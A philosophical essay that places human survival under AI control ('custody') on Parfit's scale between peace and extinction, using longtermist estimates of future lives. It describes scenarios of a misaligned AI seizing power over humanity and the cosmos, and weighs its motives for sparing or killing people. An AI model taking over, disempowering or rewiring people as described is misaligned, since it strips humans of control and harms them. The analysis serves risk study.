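# Human survival under AI control on Parfit's scale of peace, 99 percent death and extinction

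## What did Parfit compare, and why did he think the last one percent matters most?

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British philosopher at All Souls College, Oxford. On the last pages of his first book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of all people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that killing the last one percent would make the outcome worse by far more than killing the first 99 percent. People who write about human extinction still begin from this passage. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, the book as a whole launched population ethics, the study of how we should act when our choices affect both how well future people live and whether they exist at all.

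Artificial intelligence adds a fourth future that Parfit did not discuss, which this report calls custody. Humans go on living on Earth, but an AI they do not control decides what happens to them and to everything beyond Earth. Humanity survives but loses the future that peace would have brought. Whether custody is closer to peace or to extinction depends on why Parfit thought the gap between 99 percent death and extinction was the larger one, and on what he assumed about the survivors of the 99 percent war.

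### Three outcomes and two gaps

Parfit began by saying that if we destroy mankind, "as we now could", the outcome would be much worse than most people think. He compared three outcomes: "Peace", "A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population" and "A nuclear war that kills 100%". Hardly anyone disputes that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which of the two differences in value is greater. He supposed that most people would choose the first gap, between peace and the death of 99 percent (psychologists have since tested this). He believed that the second gap, between the death of 99 percent and the death of everyone, is very much greater.

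Someone can reach the majority opinion by counting deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the 99 percent war kills 7.92 billion and leaves 80 million. Killing those 80 million as well adds about one percent to the death toll. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, the economists Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept that the majority opinion is right for anyone who considers only the present generation.

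Parfit considered all later generations. He wrote that Earth will stay inhabitable for at least a billion years, whereas civilization is only a few thousand years old. If we do not destroy mankind, everything that has happened so far may be a tiny fraction of civilized human history. Extinction would cut off the rest, so the difference between 99 percent death and extinction may amount to all of that remaining history. Parfit compared the whole of this possible history to a day, of which humanity has so far lived through a fraction of a second. That is accurate, since five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to 0.43 seconds out of 24 hours. He wrote "may" rather than "will" because he was not predicting that humanity would last a billion years.

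To explain why losing the history that could still come would matter, Parfit turned to two groups who disagree about almost everything else. Classical utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. For them, the destruction of mankind would be, as the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick claimed, the greatest of all conceivable crimes, because it would remove nearly all possible happiness. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which Sidgwick called the ideal goods. They would mind extinction because the highest achievements in these areas are still to come.

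### The utilitarian sum

The arithmetic in the utilitarian case depends on the total view, which holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in all the lives it contains, whenever people live them. A happy life in the year 500,000 counts as much as an equally happy life today. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) spells out the simplifying assumptions involved, which are that a person's life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person already exists. He does not try to settle whether these assumptions are true.

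A life-year is one year lived by one person, and a normal life is rounded here to 100 life-years. Bostrom uses Parfit's figure of one billion years and adds that at least one billion people could live on Earth sustainably. That gives 10^18 life-years, or 10^16 lives. This is his most conservative estimate. It ignores settlement beyond Earth and the possibility, which Bostrom thinks real, that later lives will go better than ours. Here, "Earth-only baseline" means the assumption that humanity, given peace, would have stayed on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable.

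In the 99 percent war, 7.92 billion people each lose, on average, something like 40 years of life, which comes to about 3 × 10^11 life-years. The survivors might then need a thousand years to refill the world. If we assume, to be generous to the majority opinion, that the planet holds nobody during that time instead of the billion it could have held, that adds a loss of 10^12 life-years. The two losses together are 1.3 × 10^12 life-years, or roughly one millionth of the 10^18 that peace would have brought, whereas extinction would prevent all 10^18.

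On a scale where extinction is 0 and peace is 1, the 99 percent war is at about 0.999999. Almost the whole scale lies between that war and extinction, which matches Parfit's ranking. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco arrived at much the same figure in 1990. Counting the people who would never live, they judged extinction "something like a million times worse" (quoted in Rendall 2012, *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*).

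This result depends very little on population size. If Earth carried 8 billion people throughout instead of 1 billion, the loss during the thousand-year interruption and the value of peace would both grow eightfold. Their ratio would stay the same because it depends on the length of the interruption relative to a future of a billion years. On the total view, it hardly matters how long recovery takes, as long as humanity does recover. A recovery of 10,000 years would still lose only about one part in 100,000 of the future's value, and one of 250,000 years, roughly as long as our species has existed, would lose one part in 4,000.

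Ordinary ways of pricing disasters leave this out almost entirely. Rendall reports that in 2004 the American judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion. That comes to six cents a life when spread over 10^16 lives.

### Is it a loss if nobody is there to lose it?

The main objection to Parfit's ranking is that people who never get to live are no loss. Someone who dies in a war loses the rest of her life, but someone who is never conceived does not exist to lose anything. If only people who exist anyway count, the difference between 99 percent death and extinction shrinks to the deaths of 80 million people, and the difference between peace and 99 percent death is 99 times as large. Rendall quotes Michael Huemer's answer, "Worthwhile lives are good. More of a good thing is better." Parfit's own answer was less direct. The objection assumes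 that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and he argued that this assumption fails in cases unrelated to extinction. Suppose that a country chooses a risky energy policy, and that centuries later an accident kills thousands. The policy also changed who met whom and when they had children, so without it those particular victims would never have lived. If their lives were worth living, the policy was not worse for them, yet Parfit thought there must be a moral objection to choosing it. If he is right, an outcome can be bad without being worse for anyone, so extinction could be bad even if nobody is left to miss the future. That removes an obstacle to the total view but does not prove it. If more worthwhile lives always add value, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living must be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant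 conclusion, and defenders of the total view have to accept it or explain it away. He wanted a theory that avoided it while still explaining what is wrong with the risky policy, and he admitted in 1984 that he had not found one.

### The premise about the survivors

The sum above has a second weak point, separate from whether unborn people count. It assumes that nearly all of the next billion years of civilization would still follow a war that killed 99 percent of people. Parfit assumed the same when he equated the second gap with all the rest of history. But the 80 million survivors of a nuclear war would have only a chance at that future. Parfit never says that his argument depends on their recovery, meaning that they rebuild civilization and regain the future it would have had.

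Let p be the probability of recovery, and assume for now that a collapse without recovery is worth almost nothing compared with peace. The expected value of the 99 percent war is then about p times the value of peace. This puts the war at about p on the line, so the second gap is about p and the first is about 1 − p.

| Chance of recovery | First gap | Second gap | Second gap as a multiple of the first |
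|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | about 10,000 |
| 97% | 0.03 | 0.97 | about 32 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | one third |

Parfit's ordering holds as long as the survivors are more likely than not to recover. His claim that the difference is "very much greater" requires recovery to be much more likely than that. The factor of a million requires the chance of failure to be no more than about one in a million, and nobody can know whether it is that small. One could reply that Parfit was comparing outcomes rather than gambles, so a reader may stipulate that the survivors rebuild. That is a fair reading, but it makes the comparison less useful for judging an actual war, where we can't assume that they will.

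### Would they recover?

Few people have studied what happens to survivors of a global catastrophe. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says research has neglected the subject in its summary of *Adaptation to and Recovery from Global Catastrophe*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that Luisa Rodriguez may have spent more time on the question than anyone else, in its introduction to the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*.

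Recovery requires first that the survivors do not die out. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, judged extinction within about a generation "very unlikely" after a disaster that kills 90 percent of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes something like a nuclear winter. She still thought it "fairly unlikely" after one that kills 99.99 percent and leaves 800,000 alive. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Parfit's war would leave 80 million, far above that range.

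Rodriguez expects leftover food and goods to give survivors perhaps a year to a decade to learn to farm and fish. As few as 100 to 1,000 people might be enough to repopulate the planet. The survivors would also live in scattered groups facing different troubles, so a drought in one region would not affect the others. If 800 groups each have a 99 percent chance of perishing, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them perish is about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez calculated this for 8 million survivors in groups of 10,000; the 80 million in Parfit's case would make 800 groups of 100,000, each of which should be much harder to wipe out. She acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A nuclear winter would hit many groups at once, though she expects some regions, perhaps in the Southern Hemisphere, to suffer less.

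The evidence that survivors could rebuild civilization is much weaker than the evidence that they could stay alive. Rodriguez examined rebuilding in a rough draft that she wrote between October 2019 and April 2020 and posted more than two years later. Farming began independently in several places once the climate had settled after the last ice age, so she expects that survivors who lost it would develop it again. Industry is harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. Some historians think that the Roman Empire and Song dynasty China came close to industrial revolutions of their own, while others think that Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. With only one case to go on, Rodriguez loosely guessed that the right conditions would take about 10,000 years to arise. She then shortened that estimate because survivors would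 have books, engines to take apart and people who remembered how things used to work. She estimates that recovery would take between 100 and 33,000 years, and she puts the chance that humanity regains technological civilization at 97 to 99.99 percent.

Those odds are less reassuring than they look, because they include no separate chance that industry never returns, which is what the pessimists worry about. Rodriguez calculated the risk that natural disasters would wipe out humanity while it was still rebuilding, using a rate of one chance in 870,000 a year. Over 33,000 years, that comes to a risk of three or four percent, which leaves the 97 percent chance of survival. She warned that the draft was incomplete and probably wrong in places, and said that she now thinks permanent stagnation somewhat more likely than she did, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming difficult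 for hundreds of thousands of years.

The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic about recovery. Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* broadly summarises the chapter on collapse in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to the video, recovery from a loss of 99 percent could take centuries. On the total view, that delay is negligible. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for the academic collection *How Worlds Collapse*, commented on the video that he thinks extinction through collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely.

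The Black Death, the historical example A Happier World relies on, is weak evidence about a war that kills 99 percent. The plague killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and did little to hold back technology, but Nick Beckstead observes in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that it came before the especially rapid progress of recent centuries, so there was less for it to disrupt. He adds that the great disasters since then, the two world wars and the influenza of 1918, each seem to have killed under five percent of the world's population. He compares humanity to a sapling whose gardener has hardly ever grown one. If the sapling loses 40 percent of its branches and survives, the gardener has no grounds for confidence that it will reach its full height.

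Beckstead still guesses that recovery is "significantly more likely than not", though he calls the probability highly uncertain. He differs from the optimists mainly in where he puts the burden of proof. Bostrom would expect a collapsed civilization to be rebuilt eventually, and asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why it would last. His view is helped by the fact that survivors who fail in one millennium can try again in the next. Beckstead answers that nobody understands why progress sped up originally. The historian David Christian told him that some form of industrialization was essentially inevitable once people could pass on enough knowledge. The economic historian Joel Mokyr told him that without a peculiar scientific culture in Europe there would never have been computers, antibiotics or nuclear reactors. If Mokyr is right, a war that fell hardest on the few regions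 strong in innovative science could destroy that culture as well as kill the scientists.

Beckstead also offers some of the accounts that Bostrom asks for. During a long stall, survivors might use up the fossil fuels needed for a second industrial revolution, or a second catastrophe, perhaps caused by leftover weapons, might strike while they were weak. An authoritarian regime might also take hold and later use advanced technology to make itself permanent. In that last case, humanity would have rebuilt its industry without regaining its future. Rodriguez's odds cover only technology, so the p that Parfit's argument needs must be lower than hers, though no one has said by how much.

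Alexandrie and Eden identify population recovery as the assumption behind Parfit's argument and check it against three models of fertility. In Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more land for each survivor, better-off survivors have larger families, and the population returns to its earlier level. If social norms fix family size instead, a population that a war has cut by half stays at half of what it would have been. The Barro–Becker model, the standard tool for studying the economics of modern fertility, can give an even worse result. Scarce workers earn higher wages, which makes children more affordable but also makes the time spent raising them more expensive. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the second effect dominates once a disaster kills more than about 13 percent of people, and the long-run loss then exceeds the original one. If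 a war destroyed people and capital in equal proportion, wages would not change, and the population loss would also be permanent.

If the 99 percent loss in Parfit's war were permanent, the world would have one percent of the life-years it would have had in peace. That puts it at 0.01 on a scale where extinction is 0 and peace is 1, so the gap between peace and 99 percent death is 99 times the gap between 99 percent death and extinction. This agrees with the majority's answer that the first gap is larger, and the ratio happens to be the same as the ratio of deaths.

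The weight of this demographic argument depends on how long its models hold. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing strong conclusions from their calibration. They say that economists broadly regard the Malthusian model as irrelevant to modern fertility, but that its logic may return in the long run, for instance if evolution favours people who want many children. Parfit's argument covers ten million centuries, or a billion years. A norm of small families would have to last for most of that time to keep the population small, and it is hard to think of any norm that has lasted even 10,000 years. The demographic argument is a good reason to doubt that recovery is automatic, but a weaker reason to think that the survivors' descendants would stay few forever.

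If recovery failed, the 99 percent war would rank close to extinction on Parfit's scale. Bostrom counts unrecovered collapse as an existential catastrophe, comparable in seriousness to extinction, even though people are still alive. The arithmetic supports this. A humanity that never regained advanced technology would have little defence against natural disasters, and at Rodriguez's rate of one chance in 870,000 a year, it would last 870,000 years on average instead of a billion. Even with a billion people alive throughout, that is about 9 × 10^14 life-years, less than a thousandth of what peace would have brought. On the total view, then, the 99 percent war comes close to peace only because the survivors can expect to recover and regain the long future.

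## How can human survival under AI control be placed on Parfit's scale?

The survivors of Parfit's war lose nearly everyone they know but keep a chance to shape the long-term future. In custody, everyone might survive but have no such chance, because an AI would control the future. Comparing the two requires an account of what an AI would take from people and a way to measure how much of the value of peace would remain.

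### Takeover and custody

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. This definition is close to the one in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. It excludes AIs that a group of humans controls, and AIs that gain power by trading with humans and largely keep their side of the deals. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, although some AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways.

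Custody is one of several situations that could follow an AI takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes three things that people could lose. *Domination* means that an AI has illegitimate power over humans, which is roughly the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, even if the AI never uses it. Power over someone can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach runs a team with the players' consent and for their good. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the capacity to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

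Custody always includes disenfranchisement. It also includes domination, because the AI could overrule people on Earth at any time, even if it never does. Whether it includes incapacitation depends on the AI. On the total view, incapacitation matters most, because people who cannot build good lives add less welfare to the sum.

Bales describes a case close to custody, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization across it. Humanity would have no say in nearly everything that happened from then on, though it could still flourish on Earth. Bales leaves it partly open whether this counts as disempowerment. He suggests that an AI might leave Earth alone because it has some minimal concern for human flourishing and autonomy, or because humans have weapons so destructive, and so likely to survive a first strike, that Earth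 would not be worth the fight. Strictly, humanity is in the AI's custody only in the first case, because humans who keep the AI away with weapons still decide what happens to them on Earth.

### What an AI might leave

How much of Earth the survivors would keep depends partly on how many resources the AI would have to give up. Redwood Research treats an intact Earth as the option that requires the most, because the AI would have to avoid catastrophic environmental damage as its industry expanded, but the essay still estimates the amount at probably less than one billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. Boiling the oceans, destroying the biosphere and keeping people alive in a shelter would require less. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would require even less, perhaps one trillionth. People who existed only as software would not be living on Earth in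 the ordinary sense, so the calculations below leave them out.

A reserve for humans falls somewhere between an intact planet and a sealed shelter. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on long-term priorities, mentions an AI that conserves *Homo sapiens* "as we have done with giant pandas". The essay classes this as an existential catastrophe even though the species survives. But it also describes the AI as creating a future of near zero value. That low value is a premise of the example, so we can't use the example to judge how much the lives on the reserve would be worth.

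Custody requires an AI to be both ambitious and restrained, which is an unusual combination. Bales argues that an AI is likely to seek control of civilization only if its goals cover long periods and large scales. An AI that pursued such goals without limit would also have a reason to take Earth's resources and leave people unable to live well. An AI with more modest goals would have little reason to seek control or take those resources. So an AI that claims the galaxy but spares Earth needs some motive for sparing it.

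Redwood Research thinks a very weak motive could be enough for an AI to keep humans alive, since doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month. The AI might care slightly about humans, or it might expect compensation from someone else who does, perhaps aliens it meets later. Redwood Research guesses that a takeover would cause human extinction about 25 percent of the time, and that about 35 percent of people would die in the other cases. It describes its essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic.

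The post *But why would the AI kill us?* makes the opposing case that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Redwood Research agrees that people would die if the AI had no motive to keep them alive, so the dispute is over how likely such a motive is. One reader commented on the Redwood Research essay that he could not put the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" above 10 to 15 percent. He argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, they would probably also have prevented the takeover. That seems to me the best reason to doubt the essay's numbers, though it is a weaker objection to the possibility that somebody else offers the AI something in return for sparing us.

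None of these estimates gives the probability of a billion years of custody. Redwood Research counts a takeover as causing extinction only if everyone dies within 300 years because of it, so its 75 percent chance of survival includes futures in which humans last only a few centuries. In any case, the probability of custody is separate from how good custody would be.

### Custody and the 99 percent war

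| Outcome | People alive soon afterwards | Who decides the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | about 8 billion | humans |
| 99 percent war | about 80 million | humans, if they recover |
| Custody | anywhere from a small population to about 8 billion | an AI |
| Extinction | none | no human |

Most people may live under AI control, but humanity would lose the open future it still has in Parfit's middle outcome, a war that kills 99 percent of people. Ranked by deaths alone, survival under AI control would be much better than the war, but someone who cared only about humanity's prospects might consider it worse.

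AI could also bring about Parfit's middle outcome without taking control. Scientific American discusses the use of AI to spread engineered pathogens, including a hypothetical one that kills 99.99 percent of people. If no AI held power afterwards, the survivors would be in the same position as those of the nuclear war, but with fewer people and a harder recovery. Under AI custody, by contrast, even a large, healthy and well-educated population cannot regain control of its future by rebuilding.

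Custody might fit Bostrom's category of *flawed realisation*, in which humanity reaches mature technology, but in a way that permanently yields only a small part of the value that was possible. Whether it fits depends on how much value was possible. Bostrom writes that calculating the loss from any existential catastrophe means asking how much value there would have been without it.

### A formula for the position

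The line on which the 99 percent war was placed, with extinction at 0 and peace at 1, can hold any outcome. A formula gives the outcome's position:

**position = (value of the outcome − value of extinction) ÷ (value of peace − value of extinction)**

An outcome at 0.8 keeps four fifths of what extinction would have destroyed. It is 0.2 from peace and 0.8 from extinction. The two distances are equal at one half, so any position above that is nearer to peace. Custody could fall below 0 if life in it were worse than no life at all, or rise above 1 if people were better off under the AI than they would have been in peace. The choice of units does not affect the position, because counting in lives instead of life-years divides the top and bottom of the fraction by 100.

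The position can also be read as a gamble. If custody is at 0.8, having it for certain is exactly as good as an 80 percent chance of peace and a 20 percent chance of extinction. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines quantities of value in this way. A near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than having the other future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many moral views can be expressed this way, including some that do not judge acts by their consequences alone. So the formula doesn't commit anyone to the total view, which we assume only when we use welfare to fill in the values.

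Gambles can give the wrong position, though, if the person choosing dislikes risk. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* considers decision theories under which a person may reasonably prefer a sure thing to a gamble with a higher expected value. Such a person might choose certain custody, at 0.4 on the scale, over an even chance of peace or extinction. That choice would put custody above 0.5, although it has only 40 percent of the welfare of peace. The positions below are therefore calculated by adding up welfare, and the gambles only illustrate them.

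"Extinction" here means that everyone dies soon, because if humanity died out after a million good years, those years would have value. How people die also matters, but only slightly on this scale. Suppose that each of 8 billion people suffered for a year before dying, and that year was as bad as an ordinary year is good. That would subtract 8 billion life-years, less than one hundred-millionth of the 10^18 life-years (a billion people for a billion years) that peace would bring if humanity stayed on Earth.

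The value of peace matters far more. By "peace" Parfit means the absence of a war, which leaves mostly open what people would do for the next billion years. He could leave that vague because survivors who recover regain whatever future peace would have brought, so the size of that future hardly affects where the 99 percent war falls on the scale. But what humans have under AI custody stays the same however much they might have done without it. If the future that peace would have brought doubles in value, custody's position on the scale halves. So nobody can say whether custody is nearer to peace or to extinction without first saying what peace would have led to.

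### The result if humanity would have stayed on Earth

Parfit measured the future by how long Earth would stay habitable, so the Earth-only baseline, with its 10^18 life-years, is the natural place to begin. For the base case, assume that the AI leaves Earth intact, and that a billion people live there for a billion years with the same welfare they would have had in peace. Custody then also contains 10^18 life-years:

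**(10^18 − 0) ÷ (10^18 − 0) = 1**

The takeover itself might kill people, which would lower the figure very slightly. If 35 percent of today's 8 billion people died, as Redwood Research guesses for takeovers that stop short of extinction, and each lost 40 years, the loss would be about 1.1 × 10^11 life-years. Custody would then be at about 0.9999999, slightly closer to peace than the 99 percent war, which is at 0.999999 if the survivors are certain to recover. Any doubt about their recovery would lower the war's figure but not custody's.

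Custody scores so well because the AI takes only the rest of the galaxy, which humans would not have used on this baseline. Losing control of it does not reduce their total life-years, and control has no separate value on the total view.

The gap between custody and extinction is therefore about 10^18 life-years, the same as Parfit's second gap if the survivors of the war recover. Anyone who accepts his reasoning about the last one percent, and limits humanity's future to his billion years on Earth, should think that an AI that exterminates humanity does vastly more harm than one that keeps humanity in custody on these terms.

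By the same arithmetic, custody at 0.9999999 is better than peace with a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. Someone who held the total view and the Earth-only baseline should therefore hand the future to the AI to avoid that risk. I suspect most people would refuse. They might think that humans would have gone beyond Earth, or that governing ourselves matters apart from how happy it makes us. They might also doubt that people in custody could be as well off as people at peace.

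That last doubt depends on what welfare is. Moorhouse and MacAskill list three main accounts. If welfare consists of good experiences, it is easy to imagine equal welfare in custody, because people can enjoy their lives without controlling the galaxy. If it consists of getting what one wants, custody makes life worse for anyone who wants humanity to govern itself. On the third account, some things are good or bad for people whatever they feel or want. Parfit's examples of what might be bad in this way include being deceived and losing liberty or dignity, and custody could involve all of these even on a comfortable planet.

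It would be a poor defence of the base case to say that an AI might remove people's dissatisfaction by changing what they want. Redwood Research counts rewiring everyone's brains to approve of the AI, without their consent, as a kind of death. The assumption of equal welfare is more plausible if the AI interferes very little. Bales points out that an AI could pay for human labour, and that it might protect itself by keeping people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do. Many people today live under governments they cannot influence and still have lives worth living, though their lives might not be as good as they would be with more freedom. Survival under AI control would rank lower on the scale if it involved fewer people, worse lives or a shorter period.

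### Relative and absolute distance

A position on the scale measures relative distance, so it can change even when nothing about custody has changed. Someone who has walked ten kilometres from home is nearly at a village eleven kilometres away but has barely started towards a city a thousand kilometres away. Similarly, custody can be next to peace on one baseline and close to extinction on another.

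This helps explain why some writers put a loss of human control near the bottom of the scale. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, treats extinction, misaligned AI takeover and permanent disempowerment as futures of roughly zero value. But the top of his scale is a near-best future, a far higher standard than a billion years of ordinary peace on Earth. In his illustration, even a future that continues the main features of today's world is near the bottom, and so is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives. A future near zero on his scale can therefore still contain an enormous amount of happiness.

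The absolute distance between custody and extinction is easier to determine. Custody in the base case contains 10^16 more lives than extinction, about 1.25 million times the number of people alive today. If peace would have brought a thousand times as many lives as custody, custody would fall to 0.001 on the line but would still contain 10^16 more lives than extinction. The position on the line is useful for judging how much humanity had lost, and the number of lives is useful for deciding whether to save people from extermination once peace was out of reach.

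This count covers human lives only. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* makes a similar simplification when it measures the world's goodness as the total of human happiness and suffering. The restriction matters because Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include the AI. If the AI's own minds also have welfare, and the amount is the same whether the AI keeps humans in custody or kills them, counting it would not change the gap between the two outcomes.

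## Where does custody fall if humanity would otherwise have settled space?

Custody ranks next to peace if humanity would have stayed on Earth anyway. The space baseline assumes that humanity, given peace, would have settled much of the reachable universe. Custody still contains 10^18 life-years, so only the value of peace grows.

Even a little settlement would change the ranking. Suppose humans in peace would have made one other planet as good a home as Earth, and lived there in equal numbers for equally long. Peace would then contain 2 × 10^18 life-years, and custody would drop to one half. With nine other planets like Earth, it would drop to one tenth. In general, custody's position is one divided by the number of Earths' worth of life that peace would have brought.

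### Stars, people and time

The number of life-years in a settled universe depends on three numbers: how many stars humans could reach, how many people could live around each star, and how long they could live there. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) uses only the first two, because it estimates how many lives humanity loses by settling space later. It puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, at about 10^13. If an average star could sustain ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives with each second of delay. Over a billion years, such a population would live 10^32 life-years, which would put custody on Earth at 10^-14 on the scale.

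Bostrom also made a larger estimate, for people who exist as software. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10^42 operations a second, while a human brain performs roughly 10^17 or fewer. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^25 simulated people per star, or 10^38 in the supercluster.

In 2013 Bostrom widened the region to everything that humans could ever reach. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for any ship to catch them. He puts the limit at 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15 billion light-years. He states his inputs and his result but not the steps in between, which can be reconstructed. The ordinary matter within that distance has about 3 × 10^21 times the mass of the Sun. He seems to count one star for every hundred solar masses of matter, which gives 3 × 10^19 stars. He supposes that every thousand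 stars have, on average, one planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That makes 3 × 10^16 planets with 10^18 life-years each, or 3 × 10^34 life-years in all, and he gives 10^34 as a lower bound.

Each of those planets would hold as much life as Earth does under AI custody. The AI therefore leaves humans one planet out of roughly 10^16, which puts custody at about 10^-16 on the scale.

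The wider region has about three million times as many stars as the supercluster but only a few hundred times as many life-years, because Bostrom now assumes an average of a million people per star instead of the ten billion he allowed earlier. He admits that the inputs about stars and planets are debatable, but says that changing them by a few orders of magnitude would make little difference to a total this large. The planet count, at least, looks reasonable. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate of well over 250 million rocky planets at habitable distances from their stars in the Milky Way. The galaxy has between 100 and 400 billion stars, so there is at least one such planet for every 400 to 1,600 stars.

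In a note to the 2003 paper, Bostrom concedes that the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that another civilization will not have colonized much of it first. But even if others had already taken 99.9 percent of the reachable universe, custody would rise only from 10^-16 to 10^-13.

The 2013 estimate for emulations, which are detailed simulations of human brains, uses the same stars. Bostrom assumes that an average star lasts five billion years. With 10^25 emulated people around it, a single star would support 5 × 10^34 life-years, more than the whole reachable universe does in the biological estimate. All the stars together would support about 10^54, which puts custody at 10^-36. Unlike the biological figure, this one assumes that a simulated person has experiences. If emulations feel nothing, they add nothing to total welfare, and a universe full of them would be worth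 less than one planet of biological humans.

### Newer estimates

Bostrom's lower bounds concern how many people could exist. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many will exist on average across the different ways the future might go. He counts lives, while the figures above are in life-years, so his totals must be multiplied by 100 for comparison.

Newberry's first estimate beyond Earth covers only the Solar System. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. He assumes that population grows in proportion to the energy available, and that people would live mostly in habitats built in space. Multiplying Earth's population by two billion gives around 2 × 10^19 people. He thinks that a humanity spread across the Solar System would last between one million and five billion years, and takes the midpoint, 2.5 billion. The result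 is about 10^27 lives, or 10^29 life-years, which would put custody at 10^-11.

For the Milky Way, he multiplies by the number of stars and extends the time. New stars will form for about another ten trillion years. He averages over that period, allows for the possibility that empty space is unstable and collapses, and arrives at about 2.5 trillion years. His totals are 10^36 lives for the galaxy and 10^45 for the reachable universe. If the people are digital, the totals are 10^45 and 10^54.

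Newberry calls his report a working draft that probably contains errors, and it does. The text and the summary table disagree by a factor of ten in places. Newberry also puts the galaxy's population at 10^25, but if 2 × 10^19 people can live around one star, a hundred billion stars can support about 10^30. Correcting this would push custody down by a further factor of 100,000 in his biological scenarios for the Milky Way and beyond. Even errors this large cannot change which end of the scale custody is near.

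He also reports that Bostrom raised his own lower bounds in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), to 10^35 biological lives or 10^58 digital ones. Those bounds would put custody at 10^-19 and 10^-42.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. A version of the paper later appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). In the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill start from six of Newberry's scenarios and hold that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. They also try 10^18 and 10^14 to show that their case does not depend on speculation about space.

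Custody for a full billion years contains 10^16 lives, so it would be at 10^-8, 0.01 and 100 against those three estimates. The last figure is absurd because the estimate of 10^14 is based on humanity lasting about a million years before natural disasters or other causes end it, while custody is assumed to last a thousand times as long. A fair comparison has to give peace and custody the same protection from early extinction. The table therefore shows how many lives peace would contain if settlement succeeded, with a billion people on Earth in custody throughout.

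| What peace would have led to | Life-years in peace | Position of custody |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10^18 | 1 |
| Earth and one planet like it | 2 × 10^18 | 0.5 |
| 250 million planets in the Milky Way, each like Earth | 2.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| The Solar System, in built habitats | 10^29 | 10^-11 |
| The Virgo Supercluster for a billion years | 10^32 | 10^-14 |
| The reachable universe, one planet per thousand stars | 10^34 | 10^-16 |
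| The reachable universe, in built habitats for trillions of years | 10^47 | 10^-29 |
| The reachable universe, emulated people (Bostrom's bound) | 10^54 | 10^-36 |
| The reachable universe, digital people (Newberry's estimate) | 10^56 | 10^-38 |

The largest estimate for the reachable universe is 10^22 times the smallest. But even if the 10^34 figure were a trillion times too high, custody would still be at only 0.0001 on the scale.

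### What humans lose by staying on one planet

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. The loss from a change for the worse is the area between the old curve and the new one. On the total view, if everyone is equally well off, the height of the curve is the number of people alive. Custody is a flat line at one billion. In Bostrom's biological estimate, the curve for peace averages 10^25 people over the same billion years. If the line for custody were one millimetre above the axis, the curve for peace would reach more than twice as far as Neptune is from the Sun.

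The AI destroys nearly all the value that peace would have brought just by keeping humans on Earth, even if everyone alive at the takeover and all their descendants live long and happy lives.

Custody and peace might look alike from Earth for a long time. Bostrom points out that no civilization can expand faster than light, so one that began today would need billions of years to reach even one percent of the resources it could eventually control. A thousand years after the takeover, there might be at least as many people in custody as there would have been in peace. Most of the future they lost would have come millions or billions of years later.

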